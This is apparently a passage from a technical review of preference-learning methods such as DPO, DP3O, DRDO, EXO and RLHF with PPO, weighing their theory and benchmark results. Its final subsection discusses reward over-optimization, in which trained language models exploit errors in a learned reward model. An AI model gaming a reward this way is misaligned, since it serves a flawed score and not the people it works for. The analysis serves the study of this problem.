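REBEL's score peaks in the third round and then falls by 0.91 points, while the calibrated version's score keeps rising. The theory predicts this pattern, but the differences are too small to confirm it. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a simple win rate near 44% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Comparing models on the same prompts is more precise, but the table includes no repeated training runs, so the variation between runs is unknown. The calibrated version's best score is only 0.26 points above REBEL's best, and the calibrated version scored lower than REBEL in each of the first three rounds.

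The settings also differ from those in the theory. The calibrated run used λ = 0.0003. If its later rounds used REBEL's temperature of 0.01, calibration removed only 3% of the accumulated tilt per round. Even the exact limit would be extreme, since a score gap of 0.01 would multiply the odds by e^(0.01/0.0003), or about 3 × 10^14. By contrast, the preference distillation run multiplied the scores by 100, so a gap of 0.01 became a gap of 1. Kim and colleagues don't report how far the chat models moved from π0 in each round, which would show whether REBEL was collapsing. REBEL's scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning remained above the starting model's throughout, so any collapse was mild.

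The comparison between labels and scores does not support the faster rate. On-policy DPO beat on-policy preference distillation by 1.45 points with the length adjustment, but distillation led by 0.55 points without it. Neither gap is large enough to rank the methods. The test also may not have included the noise that distillation is supposed to avoid. If the higher-scoring response always won, as is common when a reward model supplies the labels, DPO's labels had no random noise.

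The evidence for on-policy training is stronger. Training on-policy improved preference distillation by 7.5 points, REBEL by 9 and DPO by 4.2. A separate experiment on Reddit summaries used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and five runs per method. On-policy DPO improved substantially over five rounds, while offline DPO levelled off early and declined after its first epoch.

Better coverage is a plausible cause of these gains, but the amount of data also differed. In the summary experiment, the offline student reused the responses from the first round, while the on-policy student received a new set in every round. Training the offline student on an equal number of new pairs from the starting model would separate the two explanations.

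## Combining the reward model's probabilities with human labels

Most distillation methods stop using the human labels once they have trained the reward model. But every pair in a preference dataset has both a human label and a probability from the reward model, and a student can learn from both. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) train on a weighted average of the two in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*.

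### The DP3O loss

Their method, DP3O (distilled preference probability policy optimisation), first trains a helper language model as a reward model, which the paper calls an explicit preference model. The helper scores every pair once, and the policy then trains on

DP3O loss(π) = −[α + (1 − α)p̂] log q − (1 − α)(1 − p̂) log(1 − q).

Here p̂ is the helper's probability that the recorded winner beats the loser, q is the same probability under the policy's implicit reward, and α is the weight on the human label. Setting α = 1 gives DPO, and α = 0 gives preference distillation with π0 kept in the preference model.

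In the toy case, the teacher's probability that a beats b is 0.731. With α = 0.5, the policy's target for a is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.731 = 0.866 if the annotator chose a, and 0.366 if the annotator chose b. Over many labels, these targets average 0.731. But most pairs have only one label, and if the annotator chose a, a policy that can fit each pair separately will be trained toward 0.866, which is an implicit reward difference of 1.86. This is larger than the teacher's difference of 1 but still finite, whereas DPO's target difference is infinite.

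### Explicit and implicit preference models

The case for DP3O depends on the explicit reward model learning preferences better than a DPO policy does from the same data. The reward model can't have more information than those data contain. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if both can represent the same reward functions, training is exact and the policy class contains the optimum. Any advantage must therefore come from how each kind of model generalises from limited data.

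Zhang and colleagues compared the two on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations with an assistant. They trained a "golden" reward model based on Mistral-7B, used it to relabel the pairs, and treated it as the truth in the evaluation. The policies and the explicit models started from the same fine-tuned Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. On validation pairs, the explicit model's probabilities were closer to the golden model's than the policy's were. The explicit model was also better at picking out the best and worst of 2 to 16 generated responses.

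Some features of the test favour the explicit model. The golden model has the same form, a language model with a reward layer. According to the main text, the learning rate and batch size were the same throughout, but the appendix lists ten times the policy's learning rate and twice its batch size for the explicit model. The policy saw about 4,700 prompts once, in batches of 64, so it may have been undertrained. The formula for the implicit probabilities in this comparison omits β, which was 0.05 in training. If the calculation omitted it too, every log-odds was 20 times too large, which would ruin the calibration. The ranking test is better evidence because β does not affect the order of responses.

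In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found that the explicit reward model's advantage over the implicit one depends on the test data. They trained both on three datasets. The two were equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model led in over 90% of experiments, by about 3 percentage points on average. This limits what DP3O can gain, because its teacher scores the same pairs that the teacher was trained on.

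*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found larger differences, in both directions. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
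| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Their explanation is that implicit models depend more on the exact words. When training updates the explicit model's reward layer, a new response's score changes according to how closely its internal representation resembles the winner's. An implicit reward is a sum of token log-probabilities, so making the winner's tokens more likely makes their alternatives less likely, and a paraphrase of the winner can lose reward. In one experiment, the winners agreed with a statement and the losers disagreed. The explicit models ranked paraphrases of these responses perfectly, while the implicit models ranked about 2% correctly.

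Swamy and colleagues' alternative explanation is that, for many tasks, a good reward model is simpler to learn than a good policy. Razin and colleagues tested whether this could account for the difference in accuracy by training explicit and implicit reward models to recognise routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, against 98.0% for the explicit one, yet it could not generate a single valid route. A policy can therefore learn to rank responses that it can't generate. The experiment did not measure the quality of the final policies, so Swamy and colleagues' explanation could still account for that.

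### Better labels or fresh responses?

Iterative DPO, in which a reward model labels new responses from the current policy, usually beats offline DPO. Under the coverage theory of Kim and colleagues, such gains come from on-policy sampling, whereas Zhang and colleagues attribute a large part of them to the explicit preference model. Their experiments with the 2.8-billion-parameter model can be used to roughly separate the two effects. The table gives percentage win rates under the golden reward, averaged over comparisons with the starting policy's responses and with the dataset's preferred responses.

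| Preference signal | Fixed responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset labels (fixed) or implicit model's labels (fresh) | 63.26 | 66.76 |
| Explicit model's choice of winner | – | 72.69 |
| Mixed labels (fixed) or explicit model's probabilities (fresh) | 67.95 | 74.25 |

Standard iterative DPO (72.69%) leads offline DPO (63.26%) by 9.4 points. Fresh responses alone add 3.5 points, and the explicit model's probabilities alone add 4.7. Together they add 11.0, more than the sum of their separate gains, as one would expect if explicit models are most useful for judging unfamiliar responses. Both therefore appear to explain part of iterative DPO's lead. With about 2,500 test prompts, sampling error is around one point, but the variation between training runs is unknown.

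Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Offline DPO reached 10.1% on length-adjusted AlpacaEval. Two rounds of iterative DPO raised this to 11.1% with implicit labels and 13.9% with explicit ones.

### What the estimation theorem compares

Zhang and colleagues support their claim with a bound on estimation error, which is essentially the first step of the 1/n proof for preference distillation. The bound assumes that a finite class 𝓕 of preference functions contains the true one, p*, and that no function in 𝓕 predicts exactly 0 or 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared Hellinger distance between p* and the maximum-likelihood estimate in 𝓕, fitted to n independent labelled pairs, is then at most log(|𝓕|/δ)/n. The paper's bound is 2 log(|𝓕|/δ)/n because it defines the squared distance without the factor of one half.

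The theorem applies equally to explicit and implicit models, so it gives the explicit model a smaller bound only if that model's class is smaller. Zhang and colleagues argue that it is, because in Pythia-1.4B the explicit reward layer has about 2,000 parameters and the implicit model's output layer has 103 million. But training also updates the rest of the network in both models. If we measure log|𝓕| by counting parameters, the explicit model's bound is only about 7% smaller.

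Their experiment with random labels is more persuasive. They assigned the winner of each training pair by coin flip and trained both models for three epochs. The implicit model memorised the labels almost perfectly, and its loss on real preferences rose. The explicit model's loss stayed near that of random guessing on both sets. This shows that the implicit model memorises noise much faster, though an explicit model of this size could probably memorise the labels too if trained for longer.

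Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, construct a problem with a sparse true reward and prove that learning a separate reward model for it takes significantly fewer samples than DPO. They also find that RLHF, DPO or online DPO can each perform best, depending on how the model classes are misspecified.

### Variance removed and bias added

The other theoretical argument for DP3O is about noise in the labels. If the teacher's probabilities were exactly right, replacing the labels with them would never increase the variance of the average loss, for any policy.

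For one pair, the loss with a human label is −log q if a wins and −log(1 − q) if b wins, where q is now the policy's probability for a. If a wins with probability p, the label contributes a variance of

p(1 − p) · [log(q/(1 − q))]².

In the toy case with p = q = 0.731, the label variance of the loss is 0.197. Replacing the label with its probability removes all of this variance, while giving the label a weight of α leaves a fraction α² of it, so α = 0.5 leaves a variance of 0.049. When training starts, q is 0.5 and either label gives the same loss, so the loss has no label variance. But the gradient with respect to the log-odds has a label variance of 0.197 whatever the value of q, so soft labels reduce gradient noise from the first step.

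The generalisation theorem adds the cost of a faulty teacher. Let R(π) be the expected cross-entropy between the true preference probabilities and the policy's. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(π) ≤ (average DP3O loss on the data) + O(√(V · log(|Π|/δ)/n) + log|Π|/n) + O((1 − α) · (average distance between p̂ and p*)),

where V is the sample variance of the loss across pairs. The proof also requires the policy's preference probabilities to stay away from 0 and 1. A better teacher reduces V, while a worse one increases the last term, which vanishes for DPO because α is then 1. Zhang and colleagues accordingly say that the benefit depends on the problem.

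We can see the trade-off by asking how close the average target comes to the true probability. Suppose the teacher says 0.831 when the truth is 0.731, and makes the same error on m comparisons that the student treats alike. The mean squared error of the average target is

α² · 0.197/m + (1 − α)² · 0.01.

| Comparisons sharing the error | Labels only | Equal weights | Teacher only | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
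| 1 | 0.197 | 0.052 | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.84 |

For a single comparison, a teacher that is wrong by ten percentage points is still far more accurate than one label. With more than 20 comparisons, the labels alone are better, because averaging reduces their noise but not the teacher's shared error. A fixed α below 1 therefore leaves a permanent bias unless the teacher improves. As future work, Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing α separately for each pair, with less weight on the teacher where it is unreliable.

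The calculation, like the theorem, treats the teacher as independent of the labels, although the teacher was trained on them. An overfitted teacher would give every recorded winner a probability near 1, and DP3O would then reduce to DPO. Developers could avoid this by training the teacher on half of the data and using it to score the other half.

The theorem's guarantee is also weaker than the 1/n bound for preference distillation. Its leading error term generally falls as 1/√n, and it covers only preference probabilities on pairs like those in the dataset, so the language model could still shift probability to other responses.

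### DP3O's results

In the controlled experiment, DP3O was the best offline method:

| Method | Average win rate (%) | Gain in golden reward | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.26 | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| cDPO (the same soft label for every pair) | 54.67 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Distillation of reward differences | 64.59 | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| DP3O | 67.95 | 1.39 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 72.69 | 1.71 | 2.67 |

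DP3O's advertised 42% saving in training time is relative to iterative DPO, and it takes 68% longer than ordinary DPO because of the extra model. It closes only half the performance gap between offline and iterative DPO, though Zhang and colleagues call its performance comparable to iterative DPO's. cDPO's low score suggests that soft labels help only when they differ between pairs. Every value of α below 1 that Zhang and colleagues tried beat DPO.

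DP3O was also more robust to wrong labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, it won 59.6% of comparisons, against 49.1% for DPO and 54.4% for iterative DPO. With 45% flipped, DP3O fell to 39.9% and iterative DPO to 11.3%. Iterative DPO's win rate drops more because it repeatedly selects the best and worst responses according to a teacher that has learned very little.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues used a prompted language model as the true judge and set α to 0. An explicit model trained on the judge's preferences predicted 82.4% of its choices and led to a policy that won 77.1% of comparisons with the starting policy. A different prompted model agreed with the judge only 52.2% of the time, but using it as the teacher still led to a win rate of 70.4%. Win rates against the starting policy are therefore a poor measure of the teacher's accuracy.

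At larger scale, Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and took most of the baseline figures from an earlier paper. The last two columns give the average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, Mistral (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama (%) | Six tests, Mistral | Six tests, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 6.2 | 57.34 | 62.30 |
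| DPO | 15.1 | 18.2 | 59.16 | 63.51 |
| Distillation of reward differences | 16.6 | 17.3 | 58.45 | 64.24 |
| DP3O | 17.6 | 19.3 | 60.23 | 65.27 |

The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length. DP3O has the top score in every column, but it leads the next-best method by only about a point and ties with DPO on MT-Bench. On Mistral, it leads the strongest baseline, distillation of reward differences, by 1.0 point. The paper gives this lead as 2.5 points, but that is the lead over DPO. The average over the six tests also hides a loss in arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral's score fell from 28.1 to 23.5 and Llama's from 46.3 to 43.3.

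### DRDO's reward layer and preference term

An earlier method also combines a teacher with human labels, but has no reference model. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, call it DRDO (direct reward distillation and policy optimisation). For each pair it minimises

{[r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)] − [h(x, winner) − h(x, loser)]}² − c(1 − q)^k · log[π(winner | x)/(1 − π(loser | x))],

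where q = σ(log π(winner | x) − log π(loser | x)), and the recommended settings are c = 0.1 and k = 2.

The student's scores h come from an extra linear layer, which developers discard after training. The squared term can therefore change the policy's probabilities only through the layers that the reward output shares with the language model. In the other distillation methods, the probabilities themselves encode the teacher's scores.

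The policy learns directly only from the preference term. For a long response, π(loser | x) is so small that 1 − π(loser | x) is practically 1, and the term reduces to c(1 − q)^k · L, where L is −log π(winner | x). Suppose a wins with probability p, both responses have nearly the same L, and k is 2. The average is then about

cL[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²],

which is smallest at q = p. Repeated labels thus pull the student towards the correct preference probability. With only one label per pair, the term pushes q towards 1, as DPO does.

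The gradient on the losing response comes almost entirely through the weight (1 − q)^k. Nath and colleagues treat the derivative of this weight as negligible and omit it from their gradient analysis, but at q = 0.5 and L = 100 it contributes about 100 times as much as the part they keep.

### Does distillation fail on near-ties?

Nath and colleagues motivate DRDO with pairs of responses that people find about equally good. They argue that DPO learns too little from such pairs because it gives both responses the same reward, and that pure reward distillation sends the ratio of their probabilities to infinity.

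The claim about distillation contradicts their premises. They first prove that a tie implies a reward difference of zero. The squared loss is then smallest when the student's implicit rewards are equal, so the ratio stays finite. Their proof takes the infinite ratio from an argument about DPO trained on a single label per pair, which doesn't apply to a loss with a target of zero. An overfitted teacher could still give tied responses very different scores, but DRDO learns from the same kind of teacher.

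Suppose people like responses a and b equally, and the only recorded label favours a. The reference policy produces response a 1.67 times as often as response b. Distillation from a correct teacher leaves that ratio unchanged, which is right for a tie. DP3O with α = 0.5 and β = 1 raises the ratio to 5, while DPO and DRDO's preference term both push it towards infinity. Keeping the human label therefore makes near-ties harder to handle when each pair has only one label.

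Nath and colleagues are right that ties are common. In about 17% of the UltraFeedback pairs they examined, the two responses have equal scores, so a label that names a winner is arbitrary. This is a good reason to use soft labels. They also give an example in which response A beats B 90% of the time, C beats B 67% of the time, and A and C tie. The Bradley–Terry model would predict that A beats C 82% of the time. But this limit applies to any single reward score, including the one that DRDO distils.

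A 2024 study tested DRDO on Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The researchers trained it on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4o judge its summaries of 1,000 news articles. To study ambiguous preferences, they also trained on two subsets of about 10,000 pairs each, one with confident annotators and dissimilar responses, the other with unsure annotators and similar responses.

| Training pairs | DRDO's win rate against e-DPO (%) | DRDO's win rate against DPO (%) |
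|---|---|---|
| All | 78.3 | 80.8 |
| Clear preferences | 80.9 | 79.1 |
| Ambiguous preferences | 79.0 | 79.8 |

DRDO's lead is about the same on all three sets, though it should be largest on the ambiguous pairs if better handling of near-ties explained its success. The size of the lead is also doubtful. Against human-written summaries, DRDO won 47.2% of comparisons, e-DPO 45.6% and DPO 41.5%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those figures imply that DRDO would beat e-DPO about 52% of the time and DPO about 56%. On AlpacaEval prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, DRDO beat each about 62% of the time.

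The baseline was a weak version of e-DPO because its three reward models differed only in the random initialisation of their reward layers. Fisch and colleagues had got their gains from reward models with deliberately different length biases.

Dropping the reference model let the policy move further from its starting point. After 400 training steps on UltraFeedback, DRDO's KL divergence from the starting model was 1.63 per token, compared with 0.44 for DPO at β = 0.1. A reward model of the kind DRDO learns from scored DRDO's responses above the starting model's on 33 of 40 prompts and above DPO's on 31.

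An ablation, also on 40 prompts, compared the full method with two versions that each lacked one of its two terms. Full DRDO won 85% of comparisons with the version without reward distillation and 90% with the version with only reward distillation. Nath and colleagues conclude that both terms are essential. But the version with only reward distillation never trained the policy's probabilities directly, so its poor result is not evidence about methods that distil rewards into those probabilities.

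## Distillation compared with reinforcement learning on the same reward model

Reinforcement learning can use the same teacher as distillation, and at the same temperature β its KL-regularised objective has the same optimum as the distillation loss. The two methods differ in how they reach that optimum and in the problems that arise during training. *Beyond RLHF* allows a fairly direct comparison, because Yun and colleagues derive a reinforcement learning objective from the preference model behind preference distillation, prove a bound for it and test both methods on the same summaries.

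### RLHF with an entropy term

The teacher policy π̃ is proportional to exp(r/γ). Preference distillation matches it on pairs of responses, while the reverse-KL method minimises KL(π || π̃) itself. For one prompt,

KL(π || π̃) = −(1/γ) · (average of r over π) − H(π) + constant,

where H(π) = −Σ π(y | x) log π(y | x) is the entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. The constant contains the teacher's normaliser, so nobody has to compute it. Multiplying by −γ and subtracting the usual KL penalty gives the objective to maximise:

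(average of r over π) + γ · H(π) − λ · KL(π || π0).

At γ = 0 this is the standard RLHF objective. Since the entropy term is the only addition, developers can still use PPO.

The entropy and the penalty both contain log π, so we can combine them. With α = λ/(λ + γ), the objective becomes

Σ π(y | x) {r(x, y) − (λ + γ) log[π(y | x)/π0(y | x)^α]}.

This has the same form as J, with temperature λ + γ and with π0^α in place of π0, so the optimum is proportional to π0^α · exp[r/(λ + γ)]. Because α is below 1, the exponent flattens the reference policy. At α = 0.5, the toy probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.415, 0.322 and 0.263 after rescaling. With λ = γ = 0.5, the optimum is 0.730, 0.208 and 0.062, which lies between the reference-tilted and reference-free targets at temperature 1.

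Flattening raises the probability of good responses that π0 rarely gives, but also of the vast number of nonsensical strings. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, note that entropy terms often don't noticeably improve language generation because there are so many possible outputs. Yun and colleagues flattened π0 only mildly for summarization, using λ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, which gives α = 0.83.

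### Why only the reward model pays for coverage

Theorem 7 of *Beyond RLHF* keeps the assumptions of the distillation theorem and again omits the KL penalty. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average over prompts of KL(π* || π̂) ≤ constant · [log(|Π|/δ) + (C_ℛ/γ²) · log(|ℛ|/δ)]/n.

The coverage coefficient multiplies only the term for the reward class ℛ. The reward model learns from labelled pairs sampled from μ, so its error on the target's responses depends on how well μ covers them. The student then minimises KL(π || π̃) on n prompts. Since Π contains the teacher policy, the student reaches a KL of zero and so matches the teacher on every possible response to those prompts, including responses μ never gives. It can disagree with the teacher only on new prompts, and the counting argument from the distillation proof limits how often that happens.

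A distilled student with zero loss is guaranteed to match the teacher only on the sampled pairs. Showing that it also matches on the target's responses requires the coverage assumption again.

The example of the older model that supplied the labelled pairs shows the size of the effect. There, log|Π| was 1,000, log|ℛ| was 50, and the coverage coefficients were 33 for the policy class, 5.2 for the reward class and 1.33 for pairs from the reference policy. Without the constants, the bounds times n are:

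| Method | What the student matches | γ = 1 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference distillation | Pairs from the older model | 33,000 | 3,300,000 |
| Preference distillation | Pairs from the reference policy | 1,590 | 159,000 |
| Reverse KL | Every response to each prompt | 1,260 | 27,000 |

The second column explains most of the difference. Theorem 7 assumes that the student can minimise an exact sum over all responses, but PPO estimates that sum from a few samples, and the bound doesn't account for this estimation. A distilled student that matched the teacher on every pair of responses to the same n prompts would also reproduce the teacher's whole distribution, and the same proof would give it the same bound. Yun and colleagues point out that minimising the forward KL from the teacher would also avoid the second coverage penalty, but this requires samples or normalised probabilities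 from the teacher.

They nevertheless present the theorem as confirming the common finding that RLHF outperforms DPO. Two upper bounds can't prove this, because the method with the larger bound may still have the smaller error. A proof would need a lower bound on the error of the worse method. The lower bound of Kim and colleagues isn't enough, because it covers any method that learns only from labelled pairs. It therefore also applies to the reverse-KL method, which gets all its information about preferences from such pairs.

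Nika and colleagues earlier compared bounds on expected reward for RLHF and DPO, assuming linear rewards and log-linear policies. RLHF's bound depends on the number of reward features, and DPO's depends on the number of policy features. RLHF looks better when rewards are simpler than policies and data are limited, but DPO can look better with enough data.

### The experiment in which RLHF levels off

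Yun and colleagues compared RLHF with the reverse-KL method in their setting of ten prompts with ten responses each, tuning the KL weight separately for each method and sample size. As the sample size grew, the forward KL from the target kept falling for the reverse-KL method but levelled off above zero for RLHF.

We can predict this result without running the experiment. Under their preference model, a perfect reward model gives r = γ log π*, so RLHF's optimum is proportional to

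π0(y | x) · π*(y | x)^(γ/β).

Changing β alters the exponent but does not remove π0. In this setting the logits of π0 and π* are independent, so the best β is close to γ and the remaining error comes from π0. That error is a KL of about 0.0045, half the untrained reference's 0.009. The reverse-KL method can lower λ towards zero as data accumulate, so its optimum approaches π*.

The plateau therefore follows from assuming that people's choices depend on π* alone. If choices depended on π*/π0, as DPO's formula implies, RLHF with the right β would converge to π*, and the reverse-KL method, with γ fixed at 0.5, would plateau. The experiment confirms the algebra, but it cannot show which preference model describes people.

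### Similar summaries at a similar cost

The four methods that use a reward model scored similarly on Reddit summaries. The table adds the two PPO methods and the teacher's scores to the earlier results, again with standard deviations over three seeds.

| Method | Win rate, 2.8 billion (%) | Teacher's score | Win rate, 6.9 billion (%) | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | 71.0 ± 1.3 | 2.86 ± 0.02 | 82.5 ± 0.9 | 7.64 ± 0.02 |
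| Preference distillation | 73.8 ± 1.5 | 2.91 ± 0.03 | 83.9 ± 0.6 | 7.66 ± 0.02 |
| RLHF with PPO | 72.0 ± 0.7 | 2.95 ± 0.05 | 82.0 ± 0.9 | 7.85 ± 0.03 |
| Reverse KL with PPO | 73.0 ± 0.9 | 3.03 ± 0.04 | 84.0 ± 1.0 | 7.77 ± 0.01 |

The results don't distinguish preference distillation from reverse KL, because the gaps between them are 0.8 and 0.1 points in opposite directions. Both score 1 to 2 points higher than standard RLHF, but with three seeds this only suggests that they are better.

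The methods differed more clearly in the teacher's scores. Both PPO methods scored higher than both distillation methods at each size, with a similar or smaller KL from π0 (24 to 26, against 26 to 30), but GPT-4 didn't consistently prefer their outputs. At the larger size, RLHF had the highest teacher score and the lowest win rate of the four methods.

Distillation wasn't faster than PPO either. All four methods took two and a half days, probably because they all spend much of that time generating responses. But distillation is simpler to implement because it doesn't need PPO's value network. Yun and colleagues didn't run either PPO method in their general chat experiment, so that experiment doesn't compare distillation with reinforcement learning.

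### Accurate teachers that train slowly

Razin and colleagues show that accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, can be misleading for reinforcement learning, although developers usually judge reward models by it. The reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses, also matters. In the toy case it is 0.61 under π0. Scores of 0.01, 0 and −0.01 would rank the responses just as accurately, but with a variance of only 0.000061.

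Their first theorem covers policy-gradient training with exact gradients and very small steps. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the initial reward variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this lower bound ten times larger. When the variance is low, the gradient is small, and so are the higher derivatives that would let it grow quickly. Their second theorem assumes that each response has its own parameter. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes the true reward improve arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it improve quickly by giving a high score to one good response.

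In one experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained with RLOO, and scores from the public reward model ArmoRM served as the true reward. A perfectly accurate reward model with a reward variance of 0.11 improved the true reward more slowly than reward models with variances of 0.31 to 0.63 that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly. For the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26. With longer training, gains from the imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

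Multiplying all the scores by a constant didn't change the pattern in preliminary experiments. Razin and colleagues suggest that noise dominates the sampled gradients when the variance is low, and that scaling amplifies the noise along with the signal.

They leave methods other than policy gradient to future work. For a regression loss, the answer depends on why the variance is low.

Suppose first that the teacher compresses every score, for example to 0.01, 0 and −0.01. The squared loss then starts with a small gradient, but the student also has a small gap to close, so it closes any given fraction of that gap in the same time whatever the size of the scores. However, it converges to the wrong policy, in which a has a 50.25% chance of beating b instead of 73.1%. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide for distillation too, because the target depends on the size of the scores. Dividing β by 100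 would restore the correct policy.

Suppose one response has probability 0.001 and reward 1, and a large number of other responses all have reward 0. The reward's variance is about 0.001. If every response has its own logit, the policy gradient for the good response's logit is also about 0.001, and at a step size of 1 its probability takes roughly 1,000 steps to reach one half. A response ten times rarer would take about ten times as long. A regression on the student's own responses also starts slowly, because only 0.2% of pairs include the good response.

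But a regression can train on responses that the student didn't generate. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that with a fixed reference, the target for a response depends on its reward, its reference probability and the prompt's normaliser, but not on which policy produced it. The source affects only which responses the student sees and how much weight they get. If half the training pairs include a good response that the student rarely gives, the initial gradient for that response no longer depends on how rare it is. Policy gradient can also use responses from another policy, but it has to multiply each by the ratio of the student's probability to the other policy's, which makes the gradient small again. Regression therefore avoids the slow start only when someone supplies such responses.

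Some methods within reinforcement learning also address flat objectives. Razin and colleagues note that the natural policy gradient would in theory solve the problem. REBEL approximates that method but still can't learn from a rare response until it samples one. Huang and colleagues prove that PPO without clipping, and with its reference policy reset regularly, reaches an error of ε in expected reward in a number of gradient steps that grows at most as 1/ε³. For the regression used to train Moonshot's Kimi models, which replaces β log Z with the average reward, their bound grows as 1/ε^3.5. Unlike PPO's objective, that regression is convex for log-linear policies, but using the average reward biases it towards the current policy, so it needs smaller updates. Both results assume log-linear policies and rewards that are linear in the same features.

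### Efficient exact optimisation

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, propose a method between distillation and reinforcement learning, called EXO. For each prompt, it samples K responses from π0 and defines two distributions over them:

- the teacher's, proportional to exp(r/β)
- the student's, proportional to π/π0

The loss is the KL divergence KL(student ‖ teacher). Suppose the sample contains responses a, b and c once each and β = 1. The teacher's probabilities are then 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the untrained student's are one third each, and the loss is 0.309. The loss reaches zero when the student matches the reference-tilted target. With two responses and β = 1, it is the student-first Bernoulli KL in Kim and colleagues' algorithm.

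Ji and colleagues prove that as K goes to infinity, minimising this loss moves the parameters in the same direction as maximising J, for any kind of network. EXO would then follow the path of exact reinforcement learning without needing a value network or newly sampled responses. If the student can't represent the target, it should concentrate on the target's most probable responses, as it would under reverse KL. Putting the teacher first in the loss instead gives forward KL in the limit.

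Practical sample sizes are far from the limit once the student has moved away from π0. Estimating averages under the student by reweighting responses from π0 requires on the order of e^KL samples. In Yun and colleagues' experiments, PPO reached a KL of about 24, which would require tens of billions of samples. With K = 8, EXO is better understood as distillation on small groups of responses. Its loss still has the right minimum, but its gradients needn't resemble those of reinforcement learning.

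It still did well when Ji and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Reddit summaries. GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries with the starting model's and with the ones people had preferred in the dataset.

| Method | Win rate against starting model (%) | Win rate against preferred summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 77.0 | 52.0 |
| Teacher-first KL | 70.0 | 41.0 |
| EXO | 88.5 | 64.0 |
| Best of 128 samples | 83.5 | 60.0 |

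EXO beat PPO using only scored responses from the starting model, so a method can compete with PPO without sampling new responses during training. The large gap between the two KL directions is harder to interpret, because Ji and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for both, which may not suit both equally, and forward-KL losses performed well in Sun and colleagues' experiments. In a separate test on film reviews, the forward-KL version improved with four responses per prompt and got worse with eight, while EXO kept improving. This fits the explanation that forward KL makes a student with limited capacity spread its probability over too many responses.

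### Over-optimising an imperfect reward

Training against a flawed reward model often improves the true reward at first and then reduces it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) summarises this as

true reward = d₀ + d₁ · √KL − d₂ · KL,

where KL is the policy's divergence from its starting point. If d₁ is 1 and d₂ is 0.1, the true reward peaks at a KL of 25 and is back at its starting level by 100. The paper gives this formula for reinforcement learning. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who measured the effect, had fitted that curve to best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n responses, and used a similar curve with a logarithm for reinforcement learning.

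Replacing reinforcement learning with a supervised loss doesn't remove reward over-optimization. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reviews evidence that DPO and related methods deteriorate at high KL much as reinforcement learning does, sometimes within the first pass through the data. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) proposes reducing this by reweighting the training examples. DPO's infinite targets may explain part of its decline, and soft labels would avoid that part. But in Sun and colleagues' test with a learned teacher, students trained on soft labels still exploited the teacher's errors.

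In the toy case, suppose the teacher gives c a score of 3 when its true reward is −1. At β = 1, a perfectly distilled student gives c 71% of the time, and its true expected reward falls from 0.300 to −0.47. Reinforcement learning with the same β has the same optimum. Without a penalty, it would eventually always give c, for a true reward of −1. Distillation does almost as badly at β = 0.5, with a true expected reward of −0.91. In both methods, β limits the harm from the teacher's error. Distillation's advantage is that its target always includes this limit, whereas developers can leave the penalty out of reinforcement learning.

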